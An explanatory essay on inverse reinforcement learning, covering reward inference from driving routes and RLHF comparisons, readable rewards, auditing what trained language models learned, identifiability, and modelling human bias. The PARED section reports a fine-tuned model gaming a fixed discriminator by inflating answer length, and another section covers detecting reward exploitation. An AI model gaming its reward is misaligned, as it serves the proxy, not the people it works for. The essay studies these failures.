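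Giving every stretch of road its own adjustable reward mattered much more, raising the match rate for cars from 45.5% to 49.3% with the algorithm unchanged. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) gives an example from Nottingham, England. Drivers there regularly use a road with a gate that is almost never closed. Google's data marked the road as private because of the gate, so Maps sent drivers on a long detour. The model learned to put a large positive reward on the gated stretch, and Maps now sends drivers that way.

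That is a better route, but the reward produces it by cancelling out an error in the map, so it shows little about what drivers like. A separate number for each road can record where people drive but not why, and the Google researchers accept that some of the learned rewards "do not reflect users' true latent preferences". The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so the record partly reflects the directions Maps gave them.

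### Learning from comparisons

Developers of language models also infer rewards from human choices, though usually from a different kind of choice. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training it on many documents, developers adjust it to give the kind of answers people want. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers written by experts, which is behaviour cloning applied to text and does not involve inferring a reward.

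Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they pick. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show how closely this is related to IRL. In their simplest form, both methods use the Boltzmann rule for the probability that a person chooses answer y from a set of options C:

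P(y | C) = exp(β r(y)) / Σ exp(β r(y′)), summing over every y′ in C

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y. In RLHF, C contains only the two answers on the screen, y and z, so

P(y chosen over z) = exp(β r(y)) / [exp(β r(y)) + exp(β r(z))]

In IRL, the person demonstrates an answer instead of picking one, and C contains every answer the person could have given. The two methods are the same when only two answers are possible. For example, when the office worker chooses a doughnut over fruit, the choice is both a demonstration and a comparison.

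Comparisons are much easier to compute with than demonstrations. If people pick y over z three times out of four, then with β = 1 the reward for y is ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than the reward for z, and the calculation can ignore every other answer. A demonstration requires a sum over all possible answers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Llama 3 uses, there are about 10⁵¹ answers just ten tokens long.

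Zeng and colleagues avoid that sum by turning demonstrations into comparisons. The language model writes its own answer to each prompt, and the program adjusts the reward so that the expert's answer scores higher. The program then trains the language model on the new reward and repeats these steps. The method always treats the expert's answer as the better one, which is reasonable if the expert's answers are good. But if the model writes a better answer, the program still adjusts the reward to favor the expert's.

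In RLHF the human judgements can be for or against an answer, and they usually cost less to collect than expert answers. But they often come from many people, whose preferences may not fit any single reward function. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with three people who each rank three answers consistently. Suppose the rankings, from best to worst, are A, B, C for the first person, B, C, A for the second and C, A, B for the third. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward function that matched the majority on every pair would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

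### PARED: a reward with eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use demonstrations to infer a reward that people can inspect. Their method is called PARED, short for Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations. It reduces each answer to eight numbers:

- helpfulness and harmlessness, which a separate language model scores from 1 to 10
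- the shares of the answer that belong to each of five topics, which a statistical program finds in the text
- length in tokens.

A discriminator learns to tell the expert's answers from the model's using these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. It outputs D, the estimated probability that an answer came from the expert, and the reward is log D. An answer with D = 0.5 gets a reward of −0.69, and one with D = 0.9 gets −0.11. As the language model changes, the program keeps refitting the discriminator to the model's latest answers. The set-up resembles the adversarial methods for robots, but the discriminator is simple enough for a person to read its weights.

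The main experiment started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with about 3 billion parameters. Half of the 4,000 demonstrations were answers for adults and half were answers for children, and each audience had its own discriminator. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 400 new prompts for each audience. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers left out pairs on which its two verdicts differed.

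| Training | Wins against the starting model, 4,000 demonstrations | Wins with 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED alone did worse than fine-tuning, but adding it after fine-tuning raised the win rate against the starting model from 79.0% to 85.8%. With 500 demonstrations, PARED alone did better than fine-tuning. This may be because a discriminator with 44 weights needs fewer examples than a language model learning from the full text.

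Wiliński and colleagues also compared the inferred reward with a hand-written one, and neither did better on both models they tested. When they trained the fine-tuned model to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead of using PARED, its win rate fell to 73.8%, which suggests that the discriminator had learned something useful about how the expert balanced the features. On a second small model, Gemma 3 4B, the simple average reached 75.9% and PARED only 61.8%.

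The gain in the main experiment was also not clearly larger than that from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Applied after fine-tuning, with the expert's answers as the preferred ones, DPO reached 82.0%, and its 95% confidence interval overlaps with PARED's.

The readable weights helped the researchers to diagnose a failure. When they fitted the discriminator once and then left it fixed, the fine-tuned model learned to write longer and longer answers. Their average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the expert's averaged only 532. The discriminator had given length a positive weight of 2.57 for adult answers, and its square a weight of 2.75. It measures length in units of 2,048 tokens, so the increase adds

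2.57 × (0.72 − 0.28) + 2.75 × (0.72² − 0.28²) ≈ 2.4

to the log-odds that an answer came from the expert. Leaving aside interactions with other features, that multiplies the odds by more than ten.

By the end, the discriminator rated the model's answer as more expert-like than the expert's in about 92% of pairings, but the model's win rate with the judge was only 58.1%, compared with 85.8% with regular refitting. Refitting kept the average length near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features also worked, giving a win rate of 83.7% even with a fixed discriminator. But someone has to notice which feature the model is exploiting, which would be much harder in a reward model with millions of unlabelled weights.

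Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from an AI model, GPT-5.1, and another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the results. Wiliński and colleagues warn that part of the gain may reflect the judge's bias towards a certain style or length. The experiment shows that a readable reward can move a small model towards answers that one AI model writes and another rates higher. A separate test is needed to find out whether people would also prefer those answers.

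Answers in mathematics and programming are easier to judge, because a program can check them. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses IRL in these fields to reward the intermediate steps of a solution. It learns from an expert's complete solutions, so nobody has to label each step as good or bad. In tests with two small language models on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, it outperformed earlier ways of learning such rewards.

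### Inferring what a trained model is after

Researchers can also treat the language model as the demonstrator and infer what reward would explain its behaviour. This is useful because RLHF may teach a model to do things its developers did not intend, such as favour longer answers or agree with the user.

The inference compares the model before and after training. Under the same Boltzmann-type formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose training makes one answer three times as likely and another half as likely. With β = 1, the first answer's reward is higher than the second's by ln 3 − ln 0.5, or about 1.8.

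Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested the idea on models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a reward they had chosen, and then used IRL to infer a reward from the models' outputs before and after training. The reward inferred from the smaller model correctly classified 84% of test sentences as toxic or harmless, and the one inferred from the larger model classified 89% correctly.

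They also used the inferred rewards to train fresh copies of the models. On prompts designed to provoke toxic language, the inferred reward lowered the smaller model's rate of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, while the original reward lowered it to 6.7%. The larger model was a weaker test, because even the original reward had only lowered its rate from 23.7% to 22.2%. The inferred reward lowered it to 22.3%.

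Several different rewards performed about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, since a developer can choose the one that suits the task. It is less helpful to an auditor who needs to know which goal the model has learned.

Two follow-up papers from the same group address this ambiguity. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. The distribution narrows with more evidence, and the method flags prompts on which the remaining candidate rewards differ. A narrow distribution can still be wrong if the assumed link between reward and behaviour is wrong. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on examples that the inferred reward misclassifies or barely separates,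 and reports more accurate rewards than earlier IRL methods.

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to pick out the one answer in a group that came from the trained model rather than its untrained version. The network's scores serve as the inferred reward, and their correlation with the true reward was at least 0.89. The method then splits the reward into features and looks for those that are unusually active when a model is known to be exploiting a flaw in its reward. It identified cases of exploitation with more than 90% precision. Because it needs some known examples, it is better suited to explaining a suspected fault than to finding one nobody has thought of.

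*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents a related method for finding unexpected goals, in which a language model describes in plain words what a training reward encourages. The descriptions accounted for more than 90% of the behaviour of several widely used reward models. In one case they revealed that training was making a model more willing to discuss illegal acts. The method requires the reward scores and copies of the model saved during training, so it explains a reward that developers already have rather than inferring one from behaviour alone.

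### What the tests measure

Joselowitz and colleagues could check their inferred reward against the true one because they had chosen it themselves. Nobody has a person's true reward to check against, so most studies instead test performance, as with the helicopter, or prediction, as with the taxi drivers and Google Maps. These tests make sense for a machine that has to fly or forecast traffic, but they seldom show whether the inferred reward is what the person wants.

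Google's measure would have the same limitation if someone applied it to the office worker. A machine that suggests a doughnut every morning matches the worker's choice on 8 days out of 10, and one that suggests fruit matches it on 2. The scores are the same whether the worker loves doughnuts or is trying to give them up, but the machine that suggests fruit would serve the worker better in the second case.

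## Can behaviour alone reveal what a person wants?

Watching the office worker for ten years instead of ten days would show more precisely how often the worker takes the doughnut, but not why. This is a problem of identifiability, which is how far unlimited observations could determine the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* points out that the limit comes from the model of choice, so a better estimation method does not remove it.

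The simplest ambiguity, which Ng and Russell encountered in their linear programme, is that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that further observation of an optimal demonstrator never rules out a zero reward, because a person with no preferences may behave in any way, including exactly like someone who has them. An algorithm that always recognised indifferent people would therefore mistake some people with preferences for indifferent ones.

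Two other ambiguities are harmless. If a person always picks the best option, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change what they do. Neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which is like counting in cents instead of dollars.

The Boltzmann rule eliminates the zero reward, because an indifferent worker following that rule would take each item about half the time. Some other rewards remain possible.

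### Different rewards, same behaviour

Take any reward function R, give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and define a new reward:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is called potential shaping. The reward for each step changes by the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one.

Suppose someone moves between a house and a garden, one step an hour, with γ = 0.9. The original reward is 1 for each hour of staying in the garden and 0 for everything else. Suppose also that the garden has a potential of 20 and the house a potential of 0.

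| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the house | 0 | 0 |
| Go out to the garden | 0 | 0 + 18 − 0 = 18 |
| Stay in the garden | 1 | 1 + 18 − 20 = −1 |
| Go back into the house | 0 | 0 + 0 − 20 = −20 |

Going out and staying out is worth 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 under the original reward, and 18 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = 9 under the shaped one. Staying indoors is worth 0 under both. For someone already in the garden, the original reward makes staying there worth 10 and going in for good worth 0, while the shaped reward makes them worth −10 and −20. Staying is better by 10 under both rewards.

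This works for any potentials, because they cancel along every path. Entering a state adds γΦ(s′), and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ(s′), which becomes γΦ(s′) after discounting. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no later choice can affect it.

The original reward describes someone who enjoys being in the garden, while the shaped reward describes someone who loves going out, slightly dislikes being there and dreads going back in. The two behave identically, and if both are Boltzmann-rational, they also make the same mistakes equally often.

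Another kind of change moves reward between an action's possible outcomes. Suppose sun and rain are equally likely on a walk, the walker can't tell beforehand which it will be, and staying at home gives a reward of 0.5. Someone who gets 2 from sun and 0 from rain has an expected reward of 1 from a walk, as does someone who gets 0 from sun and 2 from rain, so both will go out.

Skalse and Abate prove that these two kinds of change, alone or combined, are the only ones that leave Boltzmann-rational behaviour unchanged. They prove the same for maximum-causal-entropy behaviour, in which the person seeks reward but also keeps their choices as varied as possible.

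If the demonstrator is optimal, many more rewards fit, because any reward that makes the same actions best would fit equally well. Suppose the table also has crisps on it and the worker takes a doughnut every day. The learner can't infer whether the worker prefers fruit or crisps, so it can't determine which to bring when the doughnuts run out. A Boltzmann-rational worker would sometimes take fruit or crisps, and the frequencies would show how much less they wanted each one than a doughnut. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who are still learning to choose well. If all we know is that their average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, we can infer only which action they prefer in each state, since they may stop trying the others.

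This ambiguity matters little if the machine acts in the environment where it learned. Skalse and Abate show that for Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy behaviour, every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. For optimal behaviour, the rewards that fit agree on the best policies but may disagree about the rest. Both results assume the behavioural model is correct.

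The guarantee does not hold in a new environment. Suppose a program learns the shaped garden reward and then plans with γ = 0.99, to give more weight to the long run. Staying in the garden is now worth −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100, and going in for good is worth −20. The program would bring the person indoors and keep them there, although someone with the original reward would want to stay out. The walkers would also behave differently from each other if they moved somewhere with sun on nine days in ten. A walk would then be worth 1.8 to the one who likes sun but only 0.2 to the one who likes rain, so the one who likes rain would stay at home.

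Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can have this effect, except in environments where actions make no difference. Two rewards that both fit the old behaviour can differ in the new environment as much as any two rewards can. This is the worst case across all conceivable rewards, and practical programs consider far fewer. For example, a designer can rule out the shaped version by assuming that the reward depends only on hours spent in the garden, but that assumption about the person doesn't come from the behaviour.

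*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the comparisons used to train language models also leave the reward only partly identified, so a reward that produces a useful model may still be a poor measure of anyone's welfare.

### Watching a person in several environments

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) calculate how much of the reward function behaviour leaves unknown. They give each pair of state and action its own reward, so n states and k actions require n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknown. In the garden, two of the four numbers are unknown. At the doughnut table, with one state and two actions, only one number is unknown, the harmless constant.

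Working out the rewards from behaviour also requires the values of the states. Behaviour shows how good an action is overall, but not how much of that comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows. Observing the person in a second environment can separate the two, because the same action leads to different states there.

Suppose someone locks the garden door. In the version with rewards for states and actions, the shaped reward gives 18 for trying to go out, even if the attempt fails. A person with that reward would keep pushing at the locked door, while a person with the original reward would have no reason to, so we could tell which reward a person has by watching whether they push.

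Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant, if their transitions or discount factors differ in the right way. They subtract the logarithms of the action probabilities in one environment from those in the other, which removes the unknown reward and leaves linear equations for the values of the states. If the environments are very similar, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated behaviour become large errors in the reward.

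The locked door helps only if the 18 is given for the attempt. If it is given for arriving in the garden, as in the table above, a locked door yields nothing under either reward. No other change to the transitions would help either, since potential shaping preserves the best policies whatever the transitions are. A change in patience would still help, because with γ = 0.99 one person stays in the garden and the other goes in.

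Amin and Singh consider a learner that can choose the environments, as a psychologist chooses mazes for a mouse. If it can choose any transitions, it needs only a small number of environments to recover a reward attached to states, except for the reward's scale and an added constant. People are harder to study this way. A psychologist can't easily change how much someone cares about next year, and someone who eats fruit on holiday may want different things there than at home.

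Some wants never affect a choice. A person may care a great deal about the weather, but nothing they do will change it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a negative result about variables like the weather, which the person's actions do not affect.

### When the person's reliability is also unknown

So far we have assumed that the learner starts with the correct rule for how the person turns a reward into behaviour. A wrong rule leads to errors. Suppose instead that the learner starts without a rule and tries to infer it along with the reward.

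For the office worker, the rule comes down to β, the worker's reliability. The earlier estimate of the doughnut's advantage over fruit, 1.39, assumed that β = 1. If β is unknown, the odds of 4 to 1 show only that

exp(β × advantage) = 4, so the advantage is ln 4 / β

| β | Doughnut's advantage | The worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | Strongly prefers doughnuts but chooses carelessly |
| 1 | 1.39 | Prefers doughnuts |
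| 2 | 0.69 | Mildly prefers doughnuts and chooses carefully |
| −1 | −1.39 | Prefers fruit and reliably picks the wrong item |

Every row gives the doughnut a probability of 80%, so all four fit the ten mornings equally well. Observing more mornings would improve the estimate of β times the advantage, but would never determine either value separately.

The size of β often doesn't matter. If the same β applies to everything the worker chooses, doubling it halves every inferred reward and leaves their order unchanged. But it does matter if a machine must decide which of two colleagues with identical records of choices gets the last doughnut, because a colleague with β = 1 would gain twice as much from it as one with β = 2.

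The sign of β matters more, because it determines whether the machine should bring doughnuts or fruit. Researchers usually require β to be positive, which amounts to assuming that the machine should bring doughnuts.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend the problem from β to every way of being irrational. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p, the planner, is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and bad habits. A pair fits if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person follows.

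They also assume that the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, which no real learner does. Observing the person in more environments then adds no information, because the learner can already predict what the person will do.

Even so, every reward function R fits the observed behaviour π, because R can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

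In practice, the loss can be large. They use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, for any policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. In the doughnut example with γ = 0.9, getting the right item every day is worth 10 to the worker and getting the wrong one every day is worth 0, so the worst possible loss is 10. A machine that tosses a coin each morning loses 5 on average, whichever item the worker wants, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss.

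When several theories fit the data, scientists commonly prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this preference doesn't solve the problem here. They measure how simple something is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

Suppose the two fruit days were both Fridays, and the worker's policy is a doughnut from Monday to Thursday and fruit on Friday. A sensible account might be that the worker wants to eat less sugar, gives in when tired, and resists on Fridays after a good night's sleep. These pairs fit just as well:

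- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero. The worker wants nothing and follows the weekly pattern regardless.
- A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. The worker is perfectly rational and wants exactly this pattern.
- An anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. The worker wants the opposite every day and gets it wrong every day.

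Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. To prove that they are about as simple as any pair that fits, they reason as follows:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits. A short extra instruction, "run the planner on the reward", produces the policy, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than this pair.
2. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy one, it is "give 1 for whatever the policy does".
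3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

Every sensible account also has an opposite that fits the behaviour equally well. If a planner p and a reward R fit, so do −p and −R, where −p treats every reward as its negative, because the two minus signs cancel. The minus signs also add very little code. Suppose that each extra bit of program halves a theory's probability, and that the minus signs take three bits. The sensible account would then be only eight times as probable as its opposite, and a machine would have one chance in nine of pursuing the exact opposite of what the person wants.

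Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible account is much more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include that difference. This argument is plausible, but the mirror-image problem doesn't depend on it.

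The proof relies on one measure of simplicity, though Armstrong and Mindermann extend it to measures that also count running time. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who introduced a repost of Armstrong's essay on the result, considers the result suggestive for the methods machine learning uses to favour simple models, but notes that the proof does not clearly apply to them.

### What could settle the question

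The theorems apply to a learner that assumes nothing about people except that simple explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs what they call normative assumptions, not that it is hopeless. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply them.

Armstrong argued that nobody had stated the assumptions IRL needs in enough detail to make it work, even if some seem obvious. A reader of his essay gave the example of picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich instead of stabbing oneself, which seems to rule out the theory that people want the opposite of what they do. Armstrong agreed that any particular reward is easy to exclude, but replied that vast numbers of others remain. The assumption that "people are usually good at getting what they want", for example, is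 true of someone who makes sandwiches safely, but the same person may still be bad at resisting doughnuts.

A more precise approach is to measure reliability where the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes several studies that do this, including one that estimated people's driving skill given that hitting obstacles is bad. For the worker, the known reward could be money. If the worker chooses $2 over $1 in 88 of 100 hurried choices, and each dollar counts as one unit of reward, then β is ln(88/12), or about 2. The doughnut would then be worth about 69 cents more to the worker than the fruit. This calculation relies on the normative assumptions that the worker wants more money and is as reliable with snacks as with cash. The second assumption is doubtful for anyone who struggles with temptation.

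We could also ask the worker. Suppose β = 1 with a preference for doughnuts and β = −1 with a preference for fruit are equally likely at first, and the worker says "I'd rather have the fruit." If such statements are right nine times in ten, the probability that the worker prefers fruit rises from 50% to 90%. The ten mornings don't affect this result, because both explanations fit them equally well.

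The figure of nine in ten still needs a source. Armstrong and Mindermann count speech as more behaviour, and say that treating it as an honest and well-informed report is another normative assumption. The assumption is usually a good one, but they cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people often overlook their own biases.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out that Bob's cards are probably weaker. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that his cards are better. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer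 program, reading the code might show whether the program calculated the odds or studied Bob's manner. With a human Alice, someone would first have to work out what the activity in her brain represents.

People rarely get stuck like this in everyday life, because they constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. A language model can learn many of these assumptions from text, where people often explain one another's behaviour. If a model is told that someone pays for a gym and never goes, it is likely to infer that the person wants to exercise, not to support the gym. This is consistent with the theorems, since the model relies on human judgements about what counts as a failure. Using language models is probably the most practical way to supply the missing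 assumptions on a large scale.

But the model also learns where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. Even a model that knows what people generally say about office workers and doughnuts may be wrong about this worker.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a person's values also provide evidence about one another. Few people have ever had the chance to show how they feel about a scorpion in their bedroom, but anyone can infer it from the fact that they value their health. Many values are means to other ends, and de Font-Reaulx gives a formula for working them out. If catching flu has a value of −100 to someone who believes that a vaccine cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, then the vaccination is worth 10 to them. This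 extends inference to situations the person has never faced, which behaviour alone can't do.

The formula does not solve the mirror-image problem, however. If every value is reversed, so that flu is worth 100 and the vaccination −10, the relation between them is just as rational. That relation becomes useful once the machine has a firm starting point, such as the fact that people don't want flu. If it starts from the facts that the worker wants to avoid diabetes and believes sugar raises the risk, it can reasonably infer that the worker sees some value in choosing fruit. It still has to learn whether, for the worker, that value outweighs the taste of a doughnut.

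## What happens when the model of human error is wrong?

To infer a reward, an IRL program has to assume something about how people fall short of their goals. The Boltzmann rule treats their mistakes as random. But many human errors follow a pattern, and if the program's model of behaviour leaves that pattern out, the program may mistake the errors for preferences. Researchers call this mismatch between the model and actual behaviour misspecification.

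*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people often do. A program that attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

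Four kinds of error matter most for the office worker and the doughnuts:

- Present bias: people give extra weight to whatever happens immediately, such as the taste of a doughnut.
- False beliefs: the worker may take a doughnut because they wrongly think the fruit is old.
- Limited planning: the worker may think as far as the next meeting and no further.
- Options never considered: a box may hide the fruit on eight mornings out of ten. A worker who takes fruit whenever they see it would then have the same record as one who usually prefers doughnuts. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), who found that a wrong assumption about a person's options can be catastrophic in some cases.

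### Present bias at the doughnut table

Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. A discount factor γ can't explain this, because it shrinks the value of a payment by the same proportion for each day of delay. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person would take the $100. When the payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth $3.23 and $3.44, so the same person would prefer the $110.

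A simpler version is enough for the worker. Suppose the worker counts anything that happens after the morning at half weight, and that a doughnut has a later cost D, such as a sluggish afternoon or worse health. With β = 1, eight doughnuts in ten mornings imply that the doughnut seems 1.39 units better than fruit at the moment of choice. That figure already includes half of the later cost, so the immediate advantage must be 1.39 + 0.5D. Subtracting the whole cost gives the advantage the worker would see on giving it full weight:

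considered advantage = (1.39 + 0.5D) − D = 1.39 − 0.5D

| Later cost, D | Immediate advantage of a doughnut | Advantage at the moment of choice | Considered advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 2.39 | 1.39 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 3.39 | 1.39 | −0.61 |

All three workers take the doughnut on 80% of mornings, but the machine should bring fruit to the last one. The doughnut's considered advantage turns negative when D passes about 2.8, though this threshold depends on how strong the bias is. If D = 4 and the worker counts later harm at three quarters of its weight, the considered advantage is 1.39 − 0.25 × 4 = 0.39, so the doughnut is better.

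The ten choices don't supply D or the weight. They also don't show that the half weight is a mistake, since some people may care less about their afternoons. Even a correct diagnosis of bias would not settle whether the machine should be allowed to act on it.

### Inferring the bias along with the preference

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that models many possible people who differ in their tastes, beliefs, carelessness and how much they discount the future. Some are "naive" about their present bias and plan as if they will keep today's priorities, while others are "sophisticated" and foresee that they will give in to it.

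In one example, Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee that she will be tempted, so she takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth is sophisticated, meaning she does foresee the temptation, and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Alice's behaviour is odd whichever food she prefers. If she preferred the café, she would have walked past the shop, and if she preferred doughnuts, she would have gone to an identical shop closer to where she started. A standard IRL program has to treat her route as noise, but a program that allows for temptation can explain it.

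The researchers then showed the program three trips by one person, two ending at a doughnut shop and one reaching the café by Beth's long route. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A version that did not allow for present bias inferred that the person preferred doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people, and 54% of them chose the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that most people would agree with the program. Another experiment, with 120 people, gives clearer support. Participants who had already seen Alice go straight to the café twice, and knew she was well informed, rated temptation as the best explanation for her route. Without that background, participants more often suggested that she hadn't known about the nearer shop or liked the second one better. The program also ranked these explanations above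 temptation. A route alone is therefore poor evidence of present bias.

### Which mistakes in the model are harmless?

No one can model human error perfectly, so it matters how much damage an imperfect model does. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate.

A program that uses the Boltzmann rule with the wrong positive value of β still infers a reward that ranks every policy correctly. It also identifies the best policies for anyone who, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any other, even if the person's mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. This guarantee doesn't cover the present-biased worker with D = 4, who takes the worse item most of the time. A program that assumes perfect choices has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.

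A wrong discount factor, or a wrong account of how actions change the world, is more serious. Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that a nearly correct discount factor need not give a nearly correct reward, though a year earlier they had presumed it would. Their paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in reverse. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true if the assumed transition probabilities differ at all from those the person acts on.

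The house and garden show how this can happen. Suppose someone with γ = 0.9 likes to stay in the garden, and the program assumes γ = 0.91. One reward that makes staying out the best choice under the program's assumption is:

- 91 for each hour spent in the garden
- 1,000 for going back into the house
- −910 for going out
- 0 for staying in the house.

With γ = 0.91, staying in the garden is worth 91 / 0.09, or about 1,011, which is more than the 1,000 for going in. With the person's real discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth only 91 / 0.1 = 910. A machine that inferred this reward and then planned with γ = 0.9 would take the person indoors.

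Nobody is likely to value walking through a door ten times as much as spending an hour in the garden. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding some rewards in advance may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward isn't one of them.

They also prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the reward. A worker who prefers doughnuts by 0.01 takes one on 50.25% of mornings, and a worker who prefers fruit by 0.01 takes a doughnut on 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point is enough to mistake one worker for the other, although their preferences are opposite. The measure of distance between rewards ignores how strong a preference is, so it treats this as the worst possible error. In practice, neither worker would lose much by getting the wrong item.

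### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They do show that when actions can vary continuously, as with steering, they can always construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the program gets badly wrong. But the construction is contrived. In their example, people with one particular range of rewards are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose something within a tiny distance of the recorded action. Real biases are unlikely to line up with the recorded data like this.

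With such cases excluded, they prove that

average of (inferred reward − true reward)² ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's behaviour departs from the model's predictions. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to its predicted probability. The constant c measures how sharply the data distinguish one reward from another. As the model of human error improves, the divergence shrinks, and the upper limit on the reward error falls in proportion to it.

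The proof needs two assumptions. One is that a single reward fits the person's behaviour best, which rules out ambiguities like the one in the garden. The other, log-concavity, means roughly that once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise can't make it attractive again. If you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better won't make you choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues think this holds for many natural biases, but they give a simple navigation task where it fails.

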